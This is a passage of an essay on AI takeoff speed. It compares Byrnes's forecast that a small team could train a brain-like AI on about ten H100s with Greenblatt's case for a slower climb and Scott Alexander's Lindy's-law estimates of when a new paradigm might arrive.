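Byrnes bases his compute estimate separately on his views about what computations the brain performs, which he defends elsewhere. He says the new AI would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would need a little over three weeks at full speed, which makes his figures roughly consistent with one another.

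Much of the surprise in his scenario comes from the compute estimate. If training is this cheap, a small group needs no investors and has little reason to sell an early version. Tens of thousands of groups could do the same, and hardly anyone would notice which of them was close. If training needed a large data centre, the group would have to raise billions of dollars, probably by showing people what its system could do, so takeoff would be much less of a surprise, though it might still be fast.

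In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looks for support for the research estimate in the history of language models. Others have estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of training to a given level by a factor of three or four every year. If so, a new kind of AI might also need years of small improvements. Byrnes argues that most of this progress came from other sources, such as better data. His check is Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as

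6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer, the core learning algorithm has become only about ten times as efficient since 2018. He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new method, and that they would do so with a brain-like one too.

This is weak evidence, as Byrnes partly acknowledges. He made up the breakdown to show that his account is possible, and says he has never trained a language model. Slow progress since 2018 could also mean that further improvements exist but are hard to find. Byrnes himself believes that evolution found a vastly more efficient learning algorithm that thousands of well-funded researchers have missed.

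### The case for a slower version

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in his comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers would combine a brain-like learner with language models. He also expects that learner to work badly before it works well. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a less efficient version that can automate large parts of AI research.

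Byrnes challenged people who expect a smooth takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of thought to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a while.

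He also thinks Byrnes makes too much of AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and early Go programs that learned partly from human games got fairly close to the best players. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median player. A skilled Go player is at about 2 SD, the best human is at 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program is at 7.5. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in computation, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman took roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For future AIs near the level of top humans, he expects about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. At that rate the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation:

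10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000

Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the old Go programs, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that in this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work. The new AI would then need a year or two and vast amounts of computation to overtake people, which is very different from a breakthrough in a basement.

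Another commenter suggested instead that the brain might depend on some 20 separate innovations, and that researchers might need only a few of them to build something impressive. The commenter reasoned that evolution improves things in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. Byrnes answered that partial versions would be no better than language models and so would go unnoticed. Someone else supported him by pointing out that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

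Which of these is right depends on how researchers find the new algorithm. If they copy it from the brain, the steam engine comparison fits. If they build it by trial and error, as they did with language models, they will probably go through many working versions. Still, Byrnes is right that a working version has to beat language models before most people notice it, and beating them has become much harder since 2025. The new algorithm could therefore become superhuman soon after people notice it, even if the underlying progress is steady. But people would also be better prepared, since they would already be used to very capable language models.

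Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about 10% to a smaller surprise, a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AIs can fully automate AI research. His idea of a slower takeoff is six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, so the two men's calendar-time estimates overlap.

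### How soon a new paradigm might come

Scott Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, comes from Lindy's Law. If the last such advance came t years ago, the chance of another within s years is

s / (t + s)

With t = 9 and s = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. Alexander does the same for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. His list of breakthroughs also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from 1967. The same formula gives very different answers depending on how large an advance agents require:

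| An advance as big as | Year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander thinks human-level AI will probably use deep learning, because the brain is also a neural network. If Byrnes's algorithm is too different to count as deep learning, the last row may apply, and a breakthrough in the next few years looks much less likely. In 2025, Byrnes guessed it would take "probably 5 to 25 years". The deep learning row gives only a 37% chance of an advance in that period, with 24% before it and 39% after, so Byrnes is more confident about the timing than the formula implies.

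Alexander explains in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that the rule is for cases in which one knows nothing else about a process, which isn't quite true of AI. He expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts, because the field has far more researchers than before and AIs will soon add to them. But the rule estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, and that might not be the advance agents need. Large-scale RL and long reasoning were both major advances, but neither gave models lasting learning. The estimate is a good reply to anyone sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it can't support much more than that.

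### Would it pick up where language models stopped?

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would probably start where language models stop and continue at the same pace. In his view, large companies won't risk an unproven method while scaling still works. If scaling fails, they will spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already know about, and progress will resume with whichever works. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they have now built the data centres.

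The latest change of method, the arrival of reasoning models, only partly fits this. Progress jumped when they arrived and then sped up, but it stayed gradual enough to follow from month to month. The transformer is another reason for doubt, because its advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew as models got larger. Progress under a new design can therefore follow a steeper curve from the start.

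Byrnes's compute estimate is a more serious problem for Alexander's claim. If ten H100s are enough, a small group need not wait for large companies to run out of ideas, so the new AI could appear while language models are still improving. The pace at which companies build data centres would then be a poor guide to the new AI's pace. The existing data centres Alexander points to would also make a smooth continuation less likely. A company that can afford one training run the size of GPT-4's could instead train Byrnes's AI 1,000 times, or run many copies of it, as soon as it learned how. But if the new method needs about as much computation as language models do, only large companies could develop it, and Alexander's forecast becomes much more plausible.

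### What idle capacity would do

Large data centres could also make the discovery more gradual by making a poor version of the new method useful sooner. If the first version were 1,000 times less efficient than Byrnes's final one, training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as GPT-4. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000, so the run would cost around $13 million. People could then see the new AI working while most of the improvement was still to come.

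For this to happen, someone has to try an immature method on a large scale. If Alexander is right that the leading companies won't do so while scaling works, the method could mature in obscurity, which makes Byrnes's scenario more likely. But Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and LeCun's AMI, which have already bet against language models, have each raised more than $1 billion, enough for dozens of such runs.

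The speed of takeoff then depends largely on how much skill extra computation adds. Suppose a company's system reaches the level of a skilled human, 2 standard deviations (SD) above the median, using 1% of the company's computers. Using all of them would mean two tenfold increases in computation. If each increase added 3 SD, the middle of Greenblatt's range for AlphaZero, the system would reach 8 SD and be strongly superhuman. If each added 1.2 SD, his lower figure, it would reach 4.4 SD, just short of the best human. Takeoff would be abrupt with existing data centres in the first case, but in the second the company would have to find better algorithms or build more computers. Nobody knows which rate a new kind of learner would follow.

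AIs that do research would probably help more after the discovery than before it. Patel finds it very implausible that they could discover the algorithm for human-like learning while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. Epoch AI's test, in which models failed to match a recent training method, gives his view some support, though the proofs of 2026 make it risky to rule out discoveries by language models. Once a method works, much of the remaining work is coding and testing variants, which current agents do much better than discovering new methods.

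Training that needs little compute would also remove a current constraint on these agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making coding about 100 times faster would speed up AI research only fivefold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. If each experiment needs only ten chips, a company can run thousands at once. A thousand agents, each working as fast as one person, could do 30 person-years of research in 11 days. Byrnes's training runs of a couple of weeks would then take longer than the research. So if he is right about how much research and compute are needed, today's AI agents and data centres would make the final stage even faster than he predicts.
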